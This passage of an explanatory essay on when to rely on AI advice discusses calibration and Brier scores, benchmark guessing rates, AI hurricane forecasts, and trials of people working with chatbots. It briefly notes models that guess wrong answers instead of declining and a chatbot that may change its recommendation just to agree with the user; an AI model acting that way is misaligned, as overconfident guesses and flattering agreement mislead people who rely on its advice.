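Here b is the person's estimated probability that the model will be right, and y is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. α is the weight given to being doubtful when the model is wrong, relative to being confident when it is right. A person using this weighting should rely on the model only if b is at least α / (1 + α). This is the same threshold as the clinic's, where α is the harm of a missed emergency divided by the harm of an unnecessary urgent appointment.

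When the two mistakes were equally bad, which makes the threshold 50%, GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models, 0.569 after the researchers rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1. At a threshold of 99%, GPT-4 had the worst score, 0.379, and Alpaca, a much weaker model, had the best, 0.392. GPT-4 answered more questions correctly, but its successes also led people to expect too much of it, and at high stakes the harm from those false expectations outweighed the benefit of the extra right answers.

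The gap between 0.379 and 0.392 is small, and it comes from predicted beliefs instead of observed decisions to rely on a model. The participants saw only one answer from a model they couldn't identify, whereas Mara has used her chatbot for a year. The study is stronger evidence that a more capable model can be riskier to rely on than it is that today's models are riskier. But the danger is greatest at a 99% threshold, which is what the clinic used. A nurse who has watched the system recognise a rare tropical fever might reasonably but wrongly stop checking how it handles sprained ankles.

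### When other people's questions differ from yours

An AI's competence can also vary with the person using it. A test score is based on questions that the testers wrote, usually with care, and another person may describe the same problem differently. Choukhmane and colleagues simulated the results of following financial advice through a working life and found differences beyond those related to gender. They gave respondents a standard financial literacy quiz, then ran the simulation separately with messages from high and low scorers. Simulated people accumulated less wealth when the messages came from low scorers or from respondents with less experience of AI. The people with the most to gain from good advice may therefore benefit less from the same system.

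In *Life's Big Decisions in the Age of AI*, Ngangoue, Schotter and Wang (2026) asked ChatGPT for advice on choices such as whether to marry, have a child or get more education. They varied the social and economic background of both the person asking and the adviser ChatGPT was to play. The advice tended to confirm the choices that people in low-income groups already make, but more often prompted people in high-income groups to reconsider theirs. Even when ChatGPT recommended the same choice, it gave different reasons to different people.

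Some of this difference could be appropriate. By Raz's standard, a person's savings affect her reasons, so a poorer woman may have good grounds to keep a job that a richer one should leave. But if a chatbot would confirm a low-income person's choice whether or not it was good for her, its agreement is no better evidence than the agreement of the guru's followers. A study of how well the chatbot advised high-income people wouldn't reveal this problem.

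### Drawing a domain for the clinic

The clinic can measure how reliable the system is even if its competence is uneven. The system's success rate on a random sample from a group of patients is a fair estimate for the whole group. The managers go wrong only if they apply that figure to patients outside the group, or to a selection from it. They should therefore sample easy cases as well as hard ones. They should also write down in advance which patients the system will sort, because if staff choose cases they expect it to handle well, the measured rate no longer applies. Another advantage of using the clinic's own patients is that no developer could have trained a model on the answers.

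If the managers treat all patients as one domain, they could miss a serious problem. Suppose small children make up 5% of the patients the system rates as able to wait, and that 10% of those children have an emergency it missed, compared with 0.4% of the other patients. The system's overall error rate would be 0.88%, so it would still meet the 99% standard.

They could instead divide patients by two age groups, by whether a nurse or a receptionist typed in the symptoms, and by 20 kinds of complaint, which makes 80 groups. By the rule of three, each group needs about 300 patients whom the system rated as able to wait, with no missed emergencies. If the clinic sees 40 patients a day and the system rates two-thirds of them as able to wait, reaching the required total of 24,000 would take about two and a half years, even if those patients were spread evenly across the groups.

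A workable division puts only small children and people whose symptoms a receptionist entered into separate groups, because the system's accuracy is likely to differ for them. Suppose the 40 daily patients are 24 adults whose symptoms a nurse enters, 12 adults whose symptoms a receptionist enters, and 4 small children. The nurses keep making the decisions while staff record what the system would have recommended and follow up with every patient, including those sent home.

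If no emergencies are missed, the managers will have their 300 cases for the first group of adults in about 19 days and can begin using the system for that group. Collecting cases will take a little over five weeks for the remaining adults and nearly four months for the children. Until then, a nurse sorts these patients without the system.

The managers may also discover an unexpected limit to the system's competence. If the system misses two emergencies among the first group of adults, and both patients have diabetes, the clinic can start sending people with diabetes straight to a nurse. But the managers can't remove those patients from the count and declare the system safe for everyone else, because they chose the exclusion after seeing the errors. They need to test the system on 300 new adult patients without diabetes.

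## Stated confidence and forecasts that events later settle

The clinic could start using the triage system sooner if the system flagged the ratings it was likely to get wrong. Staff would follow the confident ratings and send the other patients to a nurse. Mara follows a similar rule when she takes a chatbot's advice more seriously because it sounds certain. The rule works only if confident answers are right more often than hesitant ones, and even a source that is usually right may not meet that condition.

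### Being right and knowing when

Suppose three chatbots answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions, and each gets 80 right. Chatbot A states 99% confidence every time, and chatbot B states 80% every time. Chatbot C states 98% for half the questions and gets 49 right, then states 62% for the other half and gets 31 right. All three are equally accurate, but B and C are calibrated, while A is badly overconfident.

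The usual way to score stated probabilities is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for checking weather forecasts:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Each of chatbot A's right answers adds almost nothing to its total, but each wrong one adds 0.98, so it scores 0.196. Chatbot B scores 0.16, because its wrong answers add only 0.64 each. Chatbot C scores 0.128. B is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help Mara decide which answers to check. C's confidence does help her, because C also separates its good answers from its doubtful ones, an ability called discrimination. A rule of following the AI only when it is sure requires both calibration and discrimination.

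The Brier score also gives a forecaster no reason to exaggerate. If she believes that the probability of an event is q but states p, she can expect a score of:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

This is lowest when p equals q, so she does best by stating what she believes. A test that counts only right answers lacks this property, because someone who doesn't know an answer loses nothing by guessing and may get lucky.

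### How often models guess

Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, made the same point about guessing when it launched AA-Omniscience, a test with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. A model gains a point for a right answer, loses one for a wrong answer, and scores zero if it declines to answer. At launch, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer to a hard question than a right one.

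The company has since dropped the questions that had become too easy. It publishes some of the rest and keeps others private, so it can check for leaks like those that spoiled the programming benchmarks. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports that 86 models scored almost the same on both sets (a correlation of 0.991), so leaked answers probably don't explain the scores.

Artificial Analysis also calculates what it calls a hallucination rate:

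hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions declined)

This rate is the number of questions a model guessed wrong divided by the number it failed to answer correctly. It's easy to mistake for the share of all the model's answers that are wrong, which is much lower.

Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported that the rate in October 2026 was 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 59%, which places it among the models more likely to guess, even though only Claude Fable 5.2 answered more questions correctly.

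The published scores are enough to work out how often three of these models are right when they do answer, leaving aside partial answers:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Right when it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 79% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 93% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 96% |

If GPT-6.2 Astra got 70% of the questions right (an illustrative figure), about 80% of the answers it gave would be right.

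Mara can treat the fact that a model answered at all as evidence that its answer is right. A model answers the questions it can get right, and Opus 5.5 also answers half of those it can't. It is therefore twice as likely to answer when it has the right answer as when it doesn't, which doubles the odds that its answer is right. The odds rise by a factor of about 1.7 for GPT-6.2 Astra, 9 for Carbon and 25 for Argon. Following a model when it gives a definite answer is thus a fairly good rule for Carbon and Argon, the two Google models, but a weak one for the others.

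Argon declines or only partly answers about half the questions, so whether it is the best adviser depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose the user gains one point from a right answer, loses k points from a wrong one, and gains nothing from no answer. Of the three models in the table, Opus 5.5 is best if k is below about 0.6, Carbon is best from there up to about 4, and Argon is best above that. Somebody settling a bet about a film might prefer Opus 5.5, while somebody looking up a drug dose should prefer Argon and also consult a pharmacist. None of the three reaches the 99% that the clinic required, though these are deliberately hard factual questions and the clinic would have to measure triage separately.

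The guessing rate can change sharply while a model's knowledge stays about the same. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* (2026) reports that the rate fell from 88% to 50% between two versions of Gemini, with accuracy almost unchanged at 53%. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI's rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra; it rose again with GPT-6.2 Astra. How readily a model guesses seems to depend on how its developer trains it as well as on how much it has learned. A user who is used to one version leaving certain questions unanswered can't assume that the next version will do the same.

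The test measures confidence only crudely, by whether a model answers or declines. It also covers only questions of fact, while Mara's question is mostly a matter of judgement.

### What readers take from the wording

Even a model with good internal signals can give its user the wrong impression of how likely its answers are to be right. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) studied this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. A language model answering a multiple-choice question assigns a probability to each option, and researchers can use the probability of the chosen option as a measure of the model's internal confidence. Participants saw only the answer and a plain-language explanation, then estimated how likely the answer was to be right.

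Steyvers and colleagues measured the calibration gap, which is the difference between people's confidence in a model's answers and the model's own confidence. They also measured the discrimination gap, which is the difference between how well people's confidence and the model's confidence distinguish right answers from wrong ones. When people read the models' default explanations, they overestimated how often the answers were right. Longer explanations increased people's confidence but not the answers' accuracy.

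The researchers then changed the explanations to use hesitant wording when internal confidence was low and firm wording when it was high. Both gaps narrowed, which suggests that much of the problem lay in the wording, since the models had useful information about their own reliability that their normal prose didn't reflect.

These experiments used old models and questions with agreed answers, so the gaps may be a different size now. The effect of length is still a warning for Mara, whose chatbot answers a question about her career with several careful paragraphs. She also can't see the model's internal confidence. She could ask it for a percentage, but it generates that number the same way as the rest of its text, so she would have to check whether the answers it rates at 80% turn out to be right 80% of the time.

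Checking stated confidence takes more cases than measuring accuracy, because each level of confidence needs its own. Mara would need about 250 answers given at 80% confidence to estimate how often such answers are right, to within five percentage points either way. If the clinic's system reported confidence near 80% for a fifth of its 40 daily patients, the managers would have 250 such answers in about a month.

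### Hurricanes

Weather forecasters have been collecting this kind of evidence for decades. While a storm is active, the US National Hurricane Center updates its forecast every six hours. Each forecast gives the storm's position and strength at set times up to five days ahead, so within days forecasters can compare it with what happened.

The center scores two things. Track error is the distance between the predicted and actual position of the storm's centre. Intensity error is the difference between its predicted and actual wind speed. Forecasters calculate each for every lead time, meaning how far ahead the forecast looked. The National Hurricane Center publishes the errors of its individual forecasts back to 1970, alongside those of simple statistical models that serve as a baseline. The baseline is there because some storms are harder to predict than others:

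skill = 1 − (forecast's error / baseline's error)

In 2025, for example, the National Hurricane Center's intensity errors in the Atlantic were larger than their five-year average, largely because many storms strengthened unusually fast. The center reported that its skill was still close to a record, because the baseline forecast it is measured against also did badly. Anyone who looked only at the raw errors would have concluded that the forecasters were getting worse.

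The center began using AI models in its operations in June 2025. It had first tested them with its partners, according to the National Weather Service. One of the models came from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and learned patterns from past weather. Traditional models instead use supercomputers to solve equations for the physics of the atmosphere.

Accounts of its first season differ. The center reported that its official track forecasts beat most models, but that DeepMind's model was slightly better than the official forecasts at short range. Michael Lowry, a meteorologist who has advised the center, writes in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026) that DeepMind's model beat the official forecasts at most lead times that year.

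For 2026, Lowry uses figures compiled by James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center, covering storms in the Atlantic and in the eastern and central Pacific up to September 6. DeepMind had the lowest track errors of any publicly available model. Its errors were also lower than the official forecast's, by as much as 30% at five days.

DeepMind's intensity forecasts were only about as accurate as the official ones. The most accurate came from HCCA, a program at the center that combines the better models and corrects their known biases as a season goes on.

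A second AI model shows why the center has to score track and intensity separately. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts built a model that predicted tracks in 2025 about as well as DeepMind's. Its intensity forecasts were worse than a simple guess based on past storms, because it greatly underestimated how strong storms would get. The European Centre has since developed a correction that cut the error by two-thirds when its developers applied it to the 2025 storms, but it doesn't yet cover the sets of multiple runs that forecasters mostly use. A forecaster who assumed from the accurate tracks that the wind speeds were also reliable could have told a coastal town to expect a much weaker storm than the one that arrived.

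### How much two seasons prove

Cangialosi and Martinez (2025), in *National Hurricane Center Forecast Verification Report*, count 347 official forecasts for the Atlantic in 2024. But these covered only 18 named storms, and a model that is wrong about a storm on Monday morning will probably still be wrong about it on Monday afternoon. The formula that converted a panel of chatbots into an equivalent number of independent ones works here too. With about 19 forecasts per storm, and assuming that errors within a storm have a correlation of 0.5, the season's forecasts are equivalent to about 34 independent ones.

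Long lead times provide even less evidence, because forecasters can score a five-day forecast only if the storm still exists five days later. The 30% advantage therefore comes from the part of the record with the fewest cases. But DeepMind and the center forecast the same storms, which removes much of the luck from the comparison, and the results have been in the same direction for two years.

DeepMind's track forecasts also held up after September. In early October, Hurricane Isaias came ashore near Destin, Florida. Meszaros's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026) reports that traditional models at first sent the storm towards Louisiana, while DeepMind's pointed to the Florida Panhandle from the start. DeepMind did worse than the center's blended forecast on intensity, though. A week after the storm, DeepMind was still ahead of the official track forecast for the season in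 both oceans, according to preliminary figures in Lowry's *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (2026).

The analysis of Isaias also tested confidence. Forecasters run a model many times with small variations to produce an ensemble, a set of possible tracks, and treat close agreement among the tracks as a sign that the forecast is fairly certain. HurriLab, a weather technology company, scored the ensembles with a measure called the fair energy score, which in essence is:

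energy score = average distance from the tracks to the real storm − ½ × average distance between the tracks

If every track in an ensemble ends 100 miles west of where the storm lands, the score is 100. If half end 100 miles west and half end 100 miles east, they miss by just as much, but the score is about 50 because their spread reflects the uncertainty. As with the Brier score, lower is better and false confidence raises the score. DeepMind's ensembles had the lowest scores at every lead time, followed by two other AI systems, and the traditional ensembles scored much worse. This is strong evidence about one storm, but it takes many storms to show that an ensemble's confidence is calibrated, because a model that is always confident could do well on any single storm.

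Leaked test data can inflate benchmark scores, but it can't explain these results, because nobody could have trained a model on a storm that hadn't formed. Google DeepMind has also released the model openly, so outsiders can run it. According to eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), the researchers' own paper in *Nature* found that the model's three-day forecasts were on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones. Outsiders now report similar gains, which makes that claim much easier to believe.

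The forecasters don't know why the model works. Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, told Meszaros that this makes them "a little uncomfortable". They rely on it anyway because they have tested it and can see its record, much as Durán and Formanek's reliabilism would allow.

### Whether the most accurate forecast is the one to follow

Suppose a county official has to decide whether to evacuate an island. DeepMind's smaller track errors aren't enough reason for her to ignore the center's forecast, because stability matters to her too, and models can shift a long way from one run to the next. Lowry gives the example of Hurricane Lowell, which brushed Hawaii in September. DeepMind's track errors were much lower than the center's, but at first its forecasts jumped around far more.

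The center gives up some accuracy to keep its forecasts steady, because people can't start and cancel an evacuation every six hours. In Raz's terms, the official has reason to avoid false starts as well as to know where the storm will go. She may therefore make better decisions with the steadier forecast even when the other is more accurate. But nobody has shown that she would, and testing it would require scoring officials' decisions, which track errors don't measure.

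The comparison is also between AI and people who could use it, since the center's forecasters had DeepMind's output. In 2026 the center added the model to some of the blends it uses. It is a little surprising that the forecasters still had larger track errors. This is presumably due in part to the preference for steadiness, and they may also have given weight to models that did worse. Dan Brown, who heads the center's hurricane operations, told AFP that specialists matter more than ever because an algorithm doesn't look at live aircraft and satellite data to work out a storm's current structure. The intensity figures are consistent with his view, but the track figures give it less support.

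### Elections, prices and wars

Forecasting tournaments apply the same method to world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench asks AI systems and people to estimate the probability of future events, such as a price rising or a government falling by a certain date. When the date arrives, the institute scores their estimates with a version of the Brier score that adjusts for how hard the questions were. The strongest human participants are superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier tournaments.

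In October 2025 the institute reported a score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best language model, GPT-4.5. A calibrated forecaster who was always 91% sure would score about 0.081, and one who was always 89% sure about 0.101, so superforecasters were only slightly ahead. The institute projected from the trend that models would catch up in late 2026, with a range from the end of 2025 to early 2028. On Metaculus, a website where people compete to predict events, an AI system from the company Mantic came eighth in the summer 2025 tournament, ahead of most of the human entrants. Rank there depends partly on how many questions an entrant answers and how often they update their forecasts, which gives AI systems an advantage.

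All these results predate the GPT-6 and Gemini 4 models, so superforecasters may no longer be ahead. The comparison is also too strict for most people, who have no superforecaster to ask. An AI a little worse than the best human forecasters could still be much better than Mara at predicting whether her industry will shrink next year.

### What makes forecasts easy to check

Storms and tournaments supply many cases, quick results and a score that everyone accepts. The event also happens whichever forecast people trust. A hurricane comes ashore somewhere even if everybody believed the wrong model, so forecasters learn how each model's prediction did. By contrast, a court that detains a defendant never learns how that person would have behaved if released.

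The clinic has some of these advantages. If the nurses and the system each state a probability that a patient has an emergency, the managers can compare their Brier scores on the same patients. But they shouldn't choose between the nurses and the system on that score alone. When a source states p and the true rate is q, the error adds (p − q)² to its expected score. Suppose the system gives a group of patients a 0.5% chance of an emergency and the true rate is 2%. The error raises the expected score for that group by only about 0.0002, which is easy to miss, but the patients' risk is twice the 1% the clinic was prepared to accept. So the managers also need to check how many of the patients rated least likely to have an emergency had one.

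Mara can use the method for parts of her problem. She could ask the chatbot how likely her project is to survive the spring budget, or how likely a recruiter is to call back within two weeks, and write the numbers down. After a year of such forecasts, she would have some idea how well the chatbot's confidence about her working life matches what happens. She could also ask how likely she is to be happy in a year if she leaves and if she stays, but she will be able to check only one of those answers.

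## Experiments comparing the AI, the person and the two together

Mara will describe her situation to the chatbot, read its reply and then make up her own mind, and she could go wrong at any of these steps. Finding out whether an AI helps someone act better on her reasons therefore takes three measurements: how well she does alone, how well the AI does alone, and how well she does when she uses it. The last two would be the same if she always followed the AI, but people rarely do that.

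Cabrera and colleagues measured how accurately people alone, the AI alone and people using the AI could spot fake hotel reviews and identify birds, as Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) describe in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On the reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people using the AI 69%. On the birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and people using the AI 90%. The AI helped people on both tasks, but the researchers had to measure the AI alone to find out that accepting all its answers would have made people even more accurate on the reviews and much less accurate on the birds.

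### Members of the public with a chatbot

In 2026 Andrew Bean and colleagues published a randomised study in *Nature Medicine* of people using chatbots to make medical decisions. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) calls it the largest user study of its kind. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, from a common cold to bleeding on the brain, and 1,298 people in Britain had to work out what was wrong and what to do, such as seeing a GP or going to hospital. Some used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they would normally use, such as a search engine or their own experience.

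Tuoi Tre News' *AI no better than other methods for patients seeking medical advice* (2026) reports that models given the scenarios directly identified the condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right action 56.3% of the time. It reports that people using the same models identified a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time. *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* reports that these people did no better than the control group at choosing actions and worse at identifying conditions.

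Bean's team read about 30 of the conversations to see what had gone wrong. People often left out important details because they didn't know what the model needed. The models sometimes gave misleading replies, or mixed good and bad suggestions, and users couldn't tell which were which. Small differences in wording could also change the advice. One participant reported a stiff neck, sensitivity to light and the "worst headache ever", and the model correctly told him to go to hospital. Another described the same symptoms but called the headache "terrible", and the model told him to lie down in a dark room.

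All three models are now old, and newer ones may be better at drawing information out of people. But more medical knowledge alone probably wouldn't have helped much, since these models could already name the condition almost every time.

The study also suggests that "the AI alone" is a misleading phrase, because the models reached 94.9% on descriptions that doctors had written. A person at home with a headache has no such description to paste in, so she couldn't have matched that figure even by following all the advice.

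### Doctors with a chatbot

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six difficult cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources. Graders who didn't know which physicians had used GPT-4 scored both the reasoning and the final diagnosis.

The physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, but that figure comes from only three runs through the six cases, with a prompt the researchers had refined. Its advantage over unaided physicians was estimated at between 2 and 30 percentage points. Even so, GPT-4 apparently outperformed the physicians, and having access to it barely improved their scores.

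Later trials have been more favourable. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, Goh's team asked 92 physicians how they would manage patients' care. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that those with GPT-4 scored higher but took longer. Everett and colleagues then built a version of GPT-4 to work with clinicians, described in *From Tool to Teammate*. Physicians did better with it whether they consulted it before or after forming their own opinion. But neither trial showed that physicians using the AI did better than the AI alone.

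Some of the newest studies report much larger gains. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those with a language model chose the right diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 physicians diagnosed 40 cases before and after seeing suggestions from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Accuracy rose from 42% to 69% among mid-career physicians and from 59% to 83% among senior physicians, though some of that rise may have come from the physicians looking at the same cases twice.

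These gains don't necessarily carry over to a busy clinic. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most randomised studies have used written cases, in which somebody has already gathered the facts. In a clinic, the nurses at the front desk have to gather those facts themselves, from patients who may be frightened.

### Good advice ignored and bad advice followed

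*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports what physicians did each time their answer differed from an AI's. Forty-six physicians who treat skin conditions each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each answer, they saw the AI's choice with the passages it cited, and could then change their own.

The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and only one of the 46 did worse. But the study's counts imply that the AI alone was right about 87.5% of the time. In 219 of the 736 cases, exactly one of the two was right to begin with:

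| Who was right at first | Cases | Physician ended up right | Physician ended up wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the AI | 171 | 110 | 61 |
| Only the physician | 48 | 31 | 17 |

Using their own judgement, the physicians avoided 31 of the AI's mistakes but missed 61 of its right answers. Each was sometimes right when the other was wrong, and someone who always knew which to believe would have been right 94% of the time.

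They ended up with the right answer in 64% of these 219 cases. They would have been right in about 22% if they had never changed their minds, and in 78% if they had always accepted the AI's answer, so they improved on their unaided score but did worse than the AI. The better an AI is relative to the person using it, the more easily she can benefit from it and the harder it is for her to improve on its answers. A trial showing that nurses do better with the triage system than without it would therefore not be evidence that their corrections improve its ratings.

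In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) reviews small studies in which doctors reading scans became much less accurate when the AI's suggestions were wrong. In another trial, a language model's errors misled even physicians trained to use AI. Sánchez also found good evidence that AI helps doctors with narrower tasks, such as spotting growths during a colonoscopy.

### Results across hundreds of experiments

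Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 review, which pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023, found the same pattern. It compared results using Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations. People using AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

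The review mostly covered older kinds of AI. For *AutoAnalysis* (2026), Vaccaro and colleagues had AI agents find and read studies of newer systems, such as language models, and the results were similar. Across 420 papers, people did better with AI than without it (g = 0.53). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 70% of people without it. The person and the AI together again did worse than whichever of them was better alone (g = −0.35).

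Only 171 of the 1,955 results behind these averages come from experiments that also tested the AI alone. The other results can't show whether people would have done better by simply accepting the AI's answers. Smaller experiments also tended to report larger benefits, so the average benefit may be somewhat exaggerated.

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. Cabrera's figures fit this idea. Assuming people's errors were independent of the AI's, people using the AI chose the right answer in about 86% of the bird cases where either the person or the AI was right but not both, compared with only about 60% of such hotel cases. If Vaccaro and colleagues are right, people who use an AI for the tasks they are worst at are likely to be worse at correcting its mistakes.

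People may be able to learn when to trust the AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a reanalysis of the studies in the 2024 review, found tentative signs that human–AI combinations did better when participants got feedback on how their answers had turned out. The clinic's nurses could get this feedback from discharge letters, but Mara can't get it for the decision she cares about. *AutoAnalysis* also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. The experiments weren't designed to test either finding, so other differences between the studies could explain both.

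### Whether to replace your judgement or add to it

Raz thought that people should stop second-guessing good advice if doing so tends to spoil it. Keren, in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*, sets out Raz's track-record argument, using the example of a person deciding whether to sell some shares. All she knows about her adviser is that the adviser makes the right decision more often than she does. If she sometimes overrules the adviser, she will match the adviser's record when she follows the advice and fall back on her own worse record when she doesn't, so she does best by letting the advice preempt her judgement. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski extended the argument from actions to beliefs, and Raz took a similar view of expert advice. McMyler (2014), in *Epistemic Authority, Pre-emption, and Normative Power*, quotes him as writing that people benefit from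 such advice only if they let it replace their own reading of the evidence.

Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and a person is right 70% of the time. If she always follows the AI, she will be right 90% of the time, but if she overrules it in a random third of their disagreements, she will be right only about 83% of the time.

Lange instead defends the total-evidence view, on which she should treat the AI's answer as a weighty reason and combine it with her own reasons. He worries that people who let an AI replace their reasons will assume it has considered everything they know, and will have no basis for their belief if they later stop trusting the AI. He also thinks that experts who keep reasoning for themselves are less likely to lose their skills.

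Suppose that yes and no are equally likely beforehand, and that the person's errors are independent of the AI's. When they disagree, either the AI is right and she is wrong, or the reverse:

probability that the AI is right = (0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) = 0.27 / 0.34 ≈ 79%

She should still follow the AI, but with 79% confidence instead of 90%. That matters if she needs to be at least 85% sure before taking a risk. When she and the AI agree, the probability that both are right rises to about 95%.

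The two views can also lead her to act differently. Suppose the AI is well calibrated and gives only 60% confidence to an answer she disagrees with. Replacing 0.9 with 0.6 and 0.1 with 0.4 gives 0.18 / 0.46, or about a 39% chance that the AI is right. Her own answer is more likely to be right, so she should keep it.

A defender of preemption could reply that the AI isn't the better judge on questions where it is only 60% sure, so Raz's condition doesn't require her to follow it there. That seems right, and it makes the two views much closer than they first appear. They differ mainly over whether she can decide in advance which questions to defer on or has to weigh each answer as it comes.

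Weighing each answer may not improve her accuracy much. Suppose the AI is 95% sure of six answers in every seven and 60% sure of the other, which makes it right 90% of the time overall. If she goes with her own view whenever the AI is only 60% sure, she will be right about 91.4% of the time. That gain is less than 1.5 percentage points, whereas overruling the AI at random in a third of disagreements lowered her accuracy by almost seven. The total-evidence view describes what an ideal reasoner would do, but someone who weighs evidence as badly as the physicians in Chanda's experiment would do better with preemption.

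### When you can decline to decide

Keren agrees that people should often defer to experts, but he thinks the track-record argument fails for beliefs. Someone deciding whether to sell shares has only two options, because if she doesn't decide, she keeps the shares. Someone deciding what to believe can also suspend judgement. If the person in the example forms a belief only when she and the AI agree, she will be wrong on 3% of all questions, compared with 10% if she always follows the AI. But she will have no answer to about a third of the questions.

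Similarly, when the nurse and the system disagree, the clinic's staff can send the patient to a doctor. Mara is in the shareholder's position, because if she never decides whether to leave her job, she stays in it.

Raz's preemptive reasons are reasons not to act on certain other reasons, and McMyler doubts that any reason for belief can be preemptive in this sense. A reason for believing something has to bear on whether it is true, and an instruction to ignore other evidence doesn't. This probably matters little in practice, because a nurse can privately believe that a patient is fine and still follow a rule to act on the system's rating.

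### When you make the same mistakes

The 79% figure assumes that the person and the AI make their mistakes independently. Let c be the probability that both are wrong. The AI alone is then right with probability 0.3 − c, and the person alone with probability 0.1 − c, so when they disagree:

probability that the AI is right = (0.3 − c) / (0.4 − 2c)

If their errors are independent, c is 0.03, and the AI is right in 79% of their disagreements. If they share twice as many errors, c is 0.06, and the AI is right in about 86%. If the person makes every mistake that the AI makes, c is 0.1, and the AI is always right when they disagree. So when they share more errors, whoever is more reliable to begin with is right in a larger proportion of their disagreements, and that is the person if the AI is only 60% sure.

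They also make an answer that the person and the AI agree on less likely to be right. When c rises from 0.03 to 0.06, the chance that it is right falls from about 95% to 92%.

The physicians in Chanda's experiment tended to be wrong on the same cases as the AI. Both were wrong in 44 cases, compared with about 27 expected if their errors had been independent. When exactly one was right, it was the AI 78% of the time, compared with an expected 74%.

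Mara's chatbot probably shares many of her errors too, so she should take its answers more seriously when they contradict hers than when they match.

### When to withhold deference

Lange's own rule is to defer to an AI that has proved itself the better judge unless one of four conditions holds:

- the question lies outside the domain in which somebody has validated the AI;
- there is evidence that it is biased or keeps making the same error;
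- a comparably reliable person or AI disagrees;
- the person has evidence that the AI probably didn't consider.

This is closer to preemption than the name "total evidence" suggests, since the person usually simply defers. It also resembles what Quigley recommends for obeying the law. He thinks it would lead to better results if people obeyed out of automatic habit, but could break the habit when something seems wrong, than if they treated the law as excluding their own reasons.

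The clinic could apply the first two conditions without relying on anyone's judgement in the moment. If nobody has tested the system on small children, or if it keeps missing emergencies in people with diabetes, the software can send those patients straight to a nurse. To apply the third condition, the clinic needs a record showing that the nurse who disagrees is about as reliable as the system. Otherwise any disagreement would be grounds for ignoring the system.

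The fourth condition is the most useful and the easiest to abuse. A nurse can see that a man is grey and sweating when nobody has entered that into the AI. But people can nearly always think of something the AI didn't know. The physicians rejected good advice 61 times, and some of them presumably thought they knew something the AI didn't.

The managers could find out by having nurses write down why they overruled the system, then checking what happened to those patients. Suppose nurses cite missing information 50 times and are right 35 times. Their true success rate in these cases is probably between 56% and 81%, so overruling the system for that reason would be better than following it if wrongly overruling it were as bad as wrongly following it.

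At the clinic, a missed emergency is 99 times as bad as an unnecessary urgent appointment, so a nurse who thinks a patient has even a 2% chance of an emergency should overrule a rating that the patient can wait. She should overrule an urgent rating only if she is more than 99% sure that the patient is safe. A sensible rule would let any nurse move a patient up the queue but require a doctor's approval to move one down. If nurses moved so many patients up that real emergencies had to wait longer, the managers would need to tighten the rule.

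Mara can deal with missing evidence more directly by giving it to the chatbot and asking again, as Lange suggests. If she adds that her difficult manager retires in March and the chatbot still recommends leaving, she can no longer dismiss the advice on the ground that it lacked that information. But she should mention the retirement without saying which answer she hopes for, or the chatbot may change its recommendation just to agree with her.

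## Experiments on whether an AI's explanations help people judge its advice

If Mara asks her chatbot why she should leave her job, it might write that her employer is losing customers, that other firms want people with her skills, and that she has sounded unhappy for a year. She can't check the recommendation, but she may hope to check these reasons. Goldman thought a novice could rarely follow an expert's argument to its conclusion. Several experiments have tested how well people can follow an AI's.

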